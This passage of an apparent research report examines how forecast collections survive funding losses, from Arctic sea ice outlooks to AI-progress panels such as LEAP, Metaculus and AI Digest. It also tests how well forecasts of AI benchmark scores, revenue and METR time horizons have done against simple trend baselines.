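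September 2025 was the 11th lowest September on NSIDC's index and the 13th lowest on the Met Office's. A forecast that gave a 70% chance of it being among the 12 lowest would have a good Brier score of 0.09 on the first index and a poor one of 0.49 on the second. Choosing an index in advance doesn't help if that index stops or changes its method before the outcome is known.

Funding cuts have generally affected the explanation of measurements before the measurements. On 15 October 2025, NSIDC (2025) stopped its monthly sea ice analyses and several online tools because funding for its Sea Ice Today website had not been renewed. It kept the daily images, the main interactive graph, the links to the index data and the announcements of each year's maximum and minimum. According to E&E News' *Shutdown, Trump budget threaten popular sea ice website*, the website was funded separately from the large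 NASA contract that pays for much of NSIDC's work. NSIDC's director, Mark Serreze, also said that most of the satellite data arrived mostly automatically. Automatic systems can keep a record going in ordinary months, but people are needed to keep it going when a sensor fails.

To save effort in 2025, the Outlook's organisers left out their usual account of current ice conditions and referred readers to the website Sea Ice Today, which lost its own funding a few months later. Germany's Sea Ice Portal could no longer offer its established air temperature services after a US agency stopped updating a weather dataset in March 2026. Old data can be vulnerable too. NSIDC warns that the long-term security of its NOAA collection depends on federal funding, and NSIDC holds the only archive of many datasets in that collection.

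Two of these efforts found new supporters. Sea Ice Today restarted its monthly analyses in September 2026 with money from a private climate fund, according to NSIDC's *About Our Analyses*. NOAA had sponsored the Arctic Report Card, an annual scientific assessment, for two decades before it ended its support in August 2026. NPR's *Trump cut funding for an Arctic climate report. Scientists produced it anyway* (2026) reports that NOAA told the editors during a routine call that the support would end immediately, and gave no reason. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, took over distribution and other support, and the 2026 report came out on 8 December.

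The Report Card was relatively easy to rescue. Its three editors worked at universities, about 100 scientists wrote the content, and an international Arctic programme already coordinated the peer review. It mainly lacked a publisher and some money. In September, AGU (2026) said the editors were still trying to close a funding gap, so the report's future beyond 2026 remained uncertain.

### What so few cases can show

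The clearest lesson is that relying on one funder is dangerous. After NSF's money ended, ARCUS's remaining income was far too small to keep even a reduced staff. But the number of funders is a poor measure of a project's security. The Outlook had six over the years and still ran out of grants, and the North American ensemble's four supporters all depend on the same federal budget. Suppose each of two funders has a one in ten chance of withdrawing in a given year. Both will withdraw in about one year in 100 if their decisions are independent, but it could be as often as one year in ten if they follow the same government's priorities.

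The evidence that routine users keep a collection alive is weaker. The North American ensemble has such users and has run since 2011, but it also has large government centres that would run seasonal models anyway. Either difference could explain why it has done better than the Outlook. SIPN South has kept going without an agency that needs its forecasts every month, and Sea Ice Today lost its NASA funding despite its popularity. Having many readers may have helped Sea Ice Today and the Report Card find new supporters afterwards, though nobody has tested this.

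Archives have a more definite but more limited benefit. They let other people score old forecasts after an organisation closes, or restart the collection without losing its history, but they can't keep the organisation open. Archiving is easy to arrange in advance and may be impossible later, especially if the closing organisation has the only copy.

Funders showed little sign of reacting to the quality of the forecasts. Rose and Inside Climate News attribute the closure of ARCUS to funding decisions and do not mention the Outlook's mediocre record against simple baselines. Accuracy may still affect survival, because the cases include no collection that had a clearly excellent record but lacked routine users. They also leave out any collections that failed after a year or two, which would be the most informative about how to start one.

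Most of these cases are from one country during one unusual period. ARCUS, Sea Ice Today, the Sea Ice Index and the Arctic Report Card all lost US federal support between about 2024 and 2026. They therefore count as fewer than four independent cases, just as climate models that share code count as fewer independent models. They are good evidence that a change in one government's priorities can affect forecasts, measurements and explanations together. They are much weaker evidence about the slower ways a collection can end, such as contributors losing interest or organisers retiring, though the Outlook had already lost a good part of its contributors before its host closed.

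## Who collects forecasts of AI progress, and how secure are these efforts?

Several groups collect forecasts of AI progress, but the largest projects have depended heavily on one philanthropic funder, which closed its forecasting fund in March 2026. The most systematic effort is a monthly panel of experts that began in 2025 and should run for at least three years. An older public platform moved between three institutions before it ended. No organisation appears to collect quantitative models of AI progress from several groups under common rules, as the North American Multi-Model Ensemble does for seasonal climate.

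### A monthly panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers also survey 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

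Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Some are about what AI models can do, such as their scores on a mathematics benchmark. Others are about investment, electricity use, jobs or how many people use AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the fourth survey covered AI's role in AI research, as well as company valuations and hiring.

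To recruit experts, the organisers listed highly cited researchers, authors of top conference papers, and staff of AI companies and think tanks. The lists grew to 4,013 people, and 280 of them (about 7%) took part. The rest of the panel joined in other ways, such as through recommendations.

People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who don't. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of the people invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The organisers therefore weight the answers so that the panel matches the invited group. If they adjusted only for effective altruism, each member with ties to the movement would count as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2. The weights hardly changed the results, but they can't correct for traits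 that nobody recorded, such as an unusual enthusiasm for forecasting.

Experts who complete every survey receive $2,000 a year, and the organisers offer prizes for accuracy as well. They use the Brier score for probabilities. For quantities, panellists usually give three numbers: a median, a 25th percentile (which they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile. The organisers score each number separately. If $q$ is the forecast for percentile $\tau$ and $y$ is the outcome, the penalty is

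$$L = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

If someone gives 20% as their 25th percentile and the outcome is 30%, the penalty is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If the outcome is 10%, it is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. Raising the reported number $q$ slightly adds $1-\tau$ per unit to the penalty when the outcome is below $q$ and subtracts $\tau$ per unit when it is above. The two balance when the forecaster thinks the outcome has a $\tau$ chance of falling below $q$, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimate.

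Large prizes can weaken this incentive, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. If only the most accurate forecaster wins, someone with ordinary views may do better by reporting an extreme forecast, because a forecast close to everyone else's is unlikely to come first.

For most questions, the published forecast is the median of the experts' own medians. The organisers also pool the experts' whole distributions, which lets them separate two kinds of variation:

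$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the experts' own variances} + \text{variance of the experts' means}$$

In one question, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, and the pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. About 53% of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty, and the rest came from disagreement between them. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 points within a typical expert's forecast and 15 points between experts.

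Panellists answer alone. In the Delphi method, which researchers have also applied to AI, organisers instead show participants anonymous feedback and ask them to answer again, aiming for a consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute let people debate in an earlier tournament, but this generally did not resolve their disagreements.

### Asking the same people again

Earlier surveys of AI researchers mostly questioned a new sample each time. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing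 such AI 15 to 25 years away.

That habit can't explain the whole change, because the date was 45 years away in the first survey and 24 years away in the 2023 survey. But differences in who answered, or small changes to the questions, could explain some of it.

A panel avoids the first of these problems. LEAP's organisers plan to repeat some questions every year, and first did so in the survey of April and May 2026. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although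 the averages changed little, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

The panel has also retained its members fairly well. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% after the first month, but by only 4% after the second. At most 399 experts and superforecasters completed the first survey, so at least 66% of them also completed the eighth.

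Results from different surveys are harder to compare. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition required an AI system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If most panellists did agree by then, the median date for agreement was 2050, with a 75% chance of it by 2065.

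The three-year gap between these experts' AGI forecast and that of the researchers surveyed in 2023 is misleading, because the definitions differ and the experts' date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does, the date by which AGI is 50% likely to have arrived is later, roughly 2057.

### Open platforms, annual surveys and small groups

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can make forecasts and update them until the question closes. It covers many subjects, including AI, and its staff settle each question using written criteria. In October 2025, Metaculus announced a policy forecasting contest with RAND, an American research organisation. The prizes total $10,000.

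Written criteria can include details that a short description leaves out. One of LEAP's scenarios mentions household robots that can make coffee in some modern homes, with occasional human guidance. A Metaculus question about household robots specifies many more details, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on an effective altruism forum.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, runs an annual survey with the AI Futures Project, the small group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites anyone to forecast benchmark scores, AI companies' revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The 2025 forecasts have come due, so the organisers can check how accurate they were. All the questions are optional. This makes it easier to take part, but a different group may answer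 each question, and someone who skips the hard ones can look more accurate than they are. LEAP, by contrast, requires its panellists to answer all or nearly all of the questions.

| Effort | Who forecasts | How often | How a question is settled | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Invited experts, superforecasters and public | Monthly; some questions repeat yearly | Named data source with a fallback, or the panel's later judgement | Usually the median |
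| AI Impacts | Authors from AI conferences | 2016, 2022 and 2023; similar questions | Milestones described in words; no reward for accuracy | Average of respondents' distributions |
| Metaculus | Anyone | Continuously | Written criteria for each question | Median, with recent forecasts counting more |
| AI Digest survey | Anyone | Yearly | Results for the year | Combination of all entries |

None of these efforts appears to routinely publish a trend baseline beside its combined forecast. LEAP shows panellists what it calls a "historical baseline", but this is the latest measurement, not a forecast. It would be better to record a baseline now than to leave the choice to whoever later assesses the panel's skill, because someone who already knows the outcomes can easily pick one that makes the panel look good or bad.

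LEAP publishes its questions and forecasts on its website, and Metaculus keeps old questions public, with the history of the crowd's forecast on each. Neither practice is quite the same as depositing the records with an outside archive, which saved the Sea Ice Outlook's submissions when its host closed.

Smaller groups publish their own forecasts. These groups include the AI Futures Project, which also runs the survey, and Sentinel, a small team that watches for possible global catastrophes. Epoch AI and METR, two research nonprofits, measure AI models' abilities and extrapolate the trends.

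Some of these groups have built quantitative models. Epoch AI, for example, has modelled how investment and automation might affect each other, and the AI Futures Project has modelled how fast AI might speed up AI research. But each group chooses its own target, dates and assumptions, so when two models give different dates, it is hard to tell whether the groups disagree about AI progress or are predicting different things. Nobody seems to have organised a common protocol, which would require each group to use the same target and lead times and to provide a set of hindcasts.

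### Who measures the outcomes?

LEAP's organisers have prepared for the loss of a data source more carefully than most. For questions about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, they use the results Epoch AI reports. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the organisers will pay it or a contractor to test AI models on the version from April 2025. If that is impossible, or if nobody has reported a score in the year before the question is due, the organisers will decide the result themselves, with advice from at least three experts outside the panel.

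The second condition exists partly because testers may lose interest in a benchmark once AI models score above 90%. The plan also depends on Epoch AI giving a contractor the problems, which are unpublished so that AI models can't learn the answers in advance.

Other outcomes have no established measurement. For example, no official body reports the share of American ride-hailing trips made in self-driving cars, so the organisers estimated it. The self-driving company Waymo had reported 250,000 rides a week, or about 36,000 a day. They put total ride-hailing trips at 13.6 million a day, which gives a share of about 0.27%. If the organisers have to make a similar estimate in 2030, an error in the total could change which forecasts look accurate.

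Existing measurements can also be revised. The question about work hours gave panellists an estimate that generative AI was assisting 2% of US work hours. A later version of the study gave a range of 1.6–6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecaster who expected a threefold rise from the first figure would have forecast 6%, but a threefold rise from the later midpoint is about 12%. That forecaster could be right about the growth and still get a poor score, much as a change of satellite sensor can create errors in sea ice forecasts. All the panellists saw the same figure, so they may have made the same mistake. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared background information makes the forecasts less independent.

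AI measurements can also change while a survey is open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The time horizon was defined as the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Only panellists who answered in the last few days could have known that the record had doubled. The experts' median of 3.4 hours therefore combines forecasts made with different information. People could compare the forecasts fairly if the survey were shorter or if they knew the date of each forecast.

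Some of LEAP's questions depend on the panel itself. One asks what percentage of panellists will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for "rapid" as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the expected share of panellists choosing "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will and otherwise nobody will, yet the first is certain that "rapid" will be a minority view. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

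The organisers have committed to at least three years of surveys, which takes the panel to mid-2028. They will need the panellists again at the end of 2030 to settle the question about progress, and possibly decades later to settle the one about AGI. If the panel ends or its membership changes substantially, the group whose opinion the forecasts predict will no longer exist.

Some of the people who forecast AI progress also measure it. LEAP's policy group includes staff of Epoch AI, and a quarter of its industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Several panellists have skipped questions because they had inside information. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on panellists recognising when they have such information.

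### From Foretell to RAND

The forecasting platform Foretell found new hosts more than once but still ended. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, founded it in early 2020. Foretell asked a crowd to forecast near-term events, such as changes in US-China relations, and used the answers as evidence about larger questions. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explained how forecasts of measurable trends could help policymakers judge which of several scenarios was becoming more likely.

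CSET describes Foretell as a pilot project. In January 2022 it became part of INFER, a larger programme run by a research laboratory at the University of Maryland and Cultivate Labs, the company that supplied the software. By then more than 2,000 people had contributed. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told them that US government policymakers would choose the questions and use the answers in decisions about policy and resources. Its organisers also hoped to expand INFER to classified government sites.

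Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended almost $8 million over two years for the Maryland laboratory to develop two forecasting platforms. INFER began moving to RAND in February 2024, about two years after its launch, and RAND (2024) formally launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* records a further gift, of $3.4 million over two years, made in August 2024 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, could spend the money as he chose and allocated it to the platform.

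In May 2025, RAND still aimed to run the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The initiative has since ended. RAND has not said on the archived site when or why, so it isn't clear whether it ended because the two-year gift did.

The archive contains accuracy rankings for each season. It also contains the 298 questions that RAND scored, with each question's outcome and the history of the crowd's combined forecast, so researchers can still test the crowd against a baseline. But the archive's list of contents does not include the 200,901 individual forecasts, which researchers would need to test whether another way of combining them would have worked better.

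INFER also suggests that regular users may not be enough to keep a forecast collection running. Government users chose its questions, but a philanthropic funder paid for much of it. In the North American ensemble, the agency that uses the forecasts every month belongs to the government that pays for most of them. Whether officials have a budget for forecasts and would have to replace any that stopped may matter more than whether they find them useful.

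### One main funder

Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the other work. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists grants of about $6.3 million over three years to the organisation that now runs LEAP. With the money for Maryland and RAND, the total is $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls, a private donor, supported LEAP's first report.

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, invited proposals that winter for AI models that forecast or help people reason, and planned to award around $8–10 million. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Its *Request for Proposals* says that the funder will still evaluate the applications but expects to support fewer projects than planned.

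The fund closed on 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for its work on AI. This is a much milder change than the one that closed ARCUS, the Sea Ice Outlook's old host, because the funder still has money and supports some forecasting. But forecasting projects may now have to compete with other AI work for grants. That could favour LEAP, which is about AI, over a platform that covers AI among other subjects. Coefficient Giving has promised to keep the fund's page online only until the end of 2026.

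The efforts also differ in cost. If all of LEAP's original participants completed 12 surveys a year, the basic payments would come to about $870,000, excluding prizes and staff. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions* (2026), Open Philanthropy recommended a $7,275 contract with Sage, the nonprofit behind AI Digest, in November 2024 for the questions in its 2025 survey. The contract probably didn't cover all the survey's costs, but an annual survey of volunteers clearly needs far less money than LEAP. If a funder withdrew, volunteers could run another such survey fairly easily, whereas LEAP would probably lose many of its experts if it stopped paying them.

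Metaculus may be more secure because it also does consulting work. However, if Epoch AI or METR stopped publishing their measurements, several efforts might be unable to score the forecasts they collect. Funding those measurements may therefore protect more forecasts than funding another platform.

### Could an official body take this on?

Two international efforts already assess the evidence on AI. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, summarises research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created an independent 40-member scientific panel on AI to publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Both can discuss other people's forecasts, but neither has a mandate to collect forecasts regularly and score them.

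Climate science already divides the work this way, with the IPCC assessing research and modelling centres running simulations. An annual UN report could similarly give an independent forecast collection a fixed deadline and a regular use for its results. But it would not automatically provide funding, and AI forecasting groups don't have budgets of their own comparable to those of the modelling centres.

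National institutes are better placed to supply measurements. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced AI models themselves, so they could run a fixed set of tests each year, with forecasters predicting the results before they are published. But the institutes' main purpose is to inform governments about security and other risks, and some of their results are too sensitive to publish. They also depend on government priorities, which can change quickly, as the recent cuts to American sea ice monitoring show. An institute could reduce that risk by letting an outside group hold the test problems and past results, as long as the group could keep the problems secret from AI developers.

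## Have forecasts of AI progress beaten simple baselines?

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly beaten the assumption that nothing will change, but there is little evidence that they beat a sensible trend baseline. Most organisers publish no baseline. One large tournament had a trend baseline, and its forecasters did no better than it, though many of the questions were not about AI. Forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. However, they overestimated progress on one coding benchmark in 2025, and arguments that AI's abilities would jump suddenly that year also turned out wrong.

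### Baselines for a rising score

"No change" is a weak baseline for AI, because the record score on a fixed test can only stay the same or rise. A straight line adds the same number of points each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, which suits quantities with no obvious ceiling, such as revenue or time horizons. Scores that cannot exceed 100% call for an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and flattens near the top. The simplest S-curve multiplies the odds of success by a constant $k$ each year, where $p_t$ is the score in year $t$:

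$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = k \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how much the choice matters. Its best score rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The odds therefore rose by a factor of about 2.2, from 0.24/0.76 = 0.32 to 0.69. Another year at that rate would give odds of 1.49, or a score of 60%.

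The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests of its o3 model. Epoch AI's highest result for o3 was 18.7%, and starting from that figure implies faster growth. The table shows this report's calculations for the end of 2026 from both starting points.

| Baseline | Starting from 24% | Starting from 18.7% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | 41% |
| Straight line | 57% | 63% |
| S-curve | 60% | 67% |
| Exponential | 69% | 89% |

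All of these were too low. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The exponential came closest, but it would have passed 100% the following year. Human forecasters can also predict impossible scores. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, some people predicted scores above the theoretical maximum on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks.

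### The surprises of 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was about 68%. Both outcomes were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions.

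AI also improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than expected at classifying images altered to fool it, where the forecast was 70.4%.

Steinhardt did not compare the forecasts with a baseline. By this reference's calculation, the MATH forecast missed by 37.6 points and "no change" would have missed by 43.4, which gives the forecast a skill score of 0.25. But researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been almost six points too high and "no change" would have been nearly perfect. The forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, so they would still have misjudged the pace of progress.

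MATH was too new to have a trend to extend. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores on other benchmarks had risen after their release. On one language test, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is only one case, and probably not a typical one, but it suggests that forecasters should have given a big jump on MATH more than a tiny probability.

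The next round went better for some forecasters. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the results. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. On MATH, Steinhardt and Metaculus both clearly beat a forecast of no change, which would have missed by 19 points. Hypermind's forecasters again gave an MMLU range that was much too low.

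Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had assigned to AI's later achievements.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
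| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Some of the superforecasters' error came from missing recent news. Steinhardt notes that in the tournament's first stage they gave only a 5% chance that the top score on MATH would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently unaware that it had just reached 50%. Contributors to the Sea Ice Outlook's September round may have made a similar mistake when they forecast less ice than was possible given the latest daily data.

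The tournament's organisers compared the forecasts with two baselines: no change, and a continuation of the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either baseline. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasters, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

This comparison covers all 38 questions that had resolved, and many of them concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions but would have done very poorly on the AI benchmarks, so the result does not show whether the AI forecasts had skill. These forecasters also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to be capturing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

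### One year ahead in 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 has the most complete published results of any recent set of AI forecasts. Its 421 forecasters found it mainly through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress.

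Epoch AI published the starting values, median forecasts and outcomes, but no baseline comparison, so the last column was calculated for this reference. Where o3 caused a score to jump while the survey was open, the table uses the later value.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Closer to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Forecast |
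| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Forecast |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Forecast |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Forecast |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Forecast |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | Forecast |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | No change |

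On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast had an RMSE of 12 points, compared with 35 for a forecast of "no change", which gives a skill score of 0.88. A stricter baseline is an S-curve that multiplies the odds on every benchmark by the same factor. Its RMSE is 14 points even when the best factor, about 4.5, is chosen in hindsight. The forecasters did slightly better without hindsight, so they may have known something about how the benchmarks differed. The odds rose by a factor of 1.7 on SWE-bench Verified and more than 8 on Cybench.

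But these are only four outcomes from one year, and a baseline that used each benchmark's own history might have done better. The measurements also had problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven tasks.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast also involved some luck. The median forecast from before o3's release was about 30% too low, and the median forecast from afterwards was about 10% too high.

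Forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified partly because they expected scores to keep climbing quickly to about 90%. On Cybench, some reasoned that AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on cyberattack skills, and others judged the test difficult without looking at the trend in its scores.

The revenue forecast easily beat a "no change" baseline, but that baseline makes little sense for companies growing this fast. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Doubling or tripling that gives $12.8 billion or $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold, so a simple exponential forecast at either rate would have missed by about as much as the forecasters did.

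AI Digest's respondents were fairly well calibrated on the benchmarks. The ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome did contain it 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The Sea Ice Outlook's contributors did far worse in 2012 and 2013, when most of their ranges missed. However, fewer than half of AI Digest's respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may have been the more careful ones.

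AI Digest's survey for 2026 cannot be scored until the year is over.

### Scoring the expert panel early

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has mostly underestimated progress so far. Todd, a panellist who writes about AI, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. In 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected, but the best score passed that a year early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%.

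Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to almost 19%, because both roughly double the odds.

Scoring forecasts early exaggerates how often they were too low, though. A forecast of a record for the end of 2026 proves too low as soon as the record passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. For example, the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies, which may well prove too high. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or economic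 output by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

Forecasts of distant milestones can miss by much more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, who gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

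### Grading "AI 2027" and other predictions

The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, described AI progress through 2027 in unusual detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group compared the actual pace of events in 2025 with the pace in the scenario. For example, if something took nine months instead of the predicted six, its pace would be 67%. The group estimated the overall pace at about 65%, so progress was generally slower than it had predicted.

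AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the scenario missed by 10.5 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

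The overall figure depends on how the grades are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, so giving every prediction equal weight raises the average to 75%. The group gave each category equal weight instead because it considered computing power less informative about AI's abilities. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace in the original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

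In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate to 70–90%. The new estimate left out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. Removing a large miss such as SWE-bench Verified would raise the estimate even if AI progress had not sped up, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

By November, AI progress had overtaken the scenario on at least one measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. Their calculation relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

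The pace figure shows whether events were ahead of or behind the scenario, but not whether the scenario had skill, since a simple trend might have been closer. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That 48% success rate doesn't establish skill either, because it could be impressive or poor depending on how likely the events seemed beforehand.

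### Extending the time-horizon trend

Time horizons allow a fairer test of a trend baseline, because METR published an estimated rate of growth in advance. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about one hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled every seven months over the long run. If a horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

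The table extends the trend by 20 months, to November 2026. The straight line adds half an hour every seven months, on the assumption that the horizon had grown from half an hour to an hour in the previous seven months.

| Baseline from March 2025 | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| Straight line | 2.4 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 32 hours |
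| **METR's measurement** | **Up to 27 hours** |

The measurement comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months. The increase from 1 hour to 27 hours took about 4.75 doublings, so the average over the whole period was slower, at one doubling every 4.2 months.

The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the total from 170 tasks to 228, and those that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR added much longer tasks in November.

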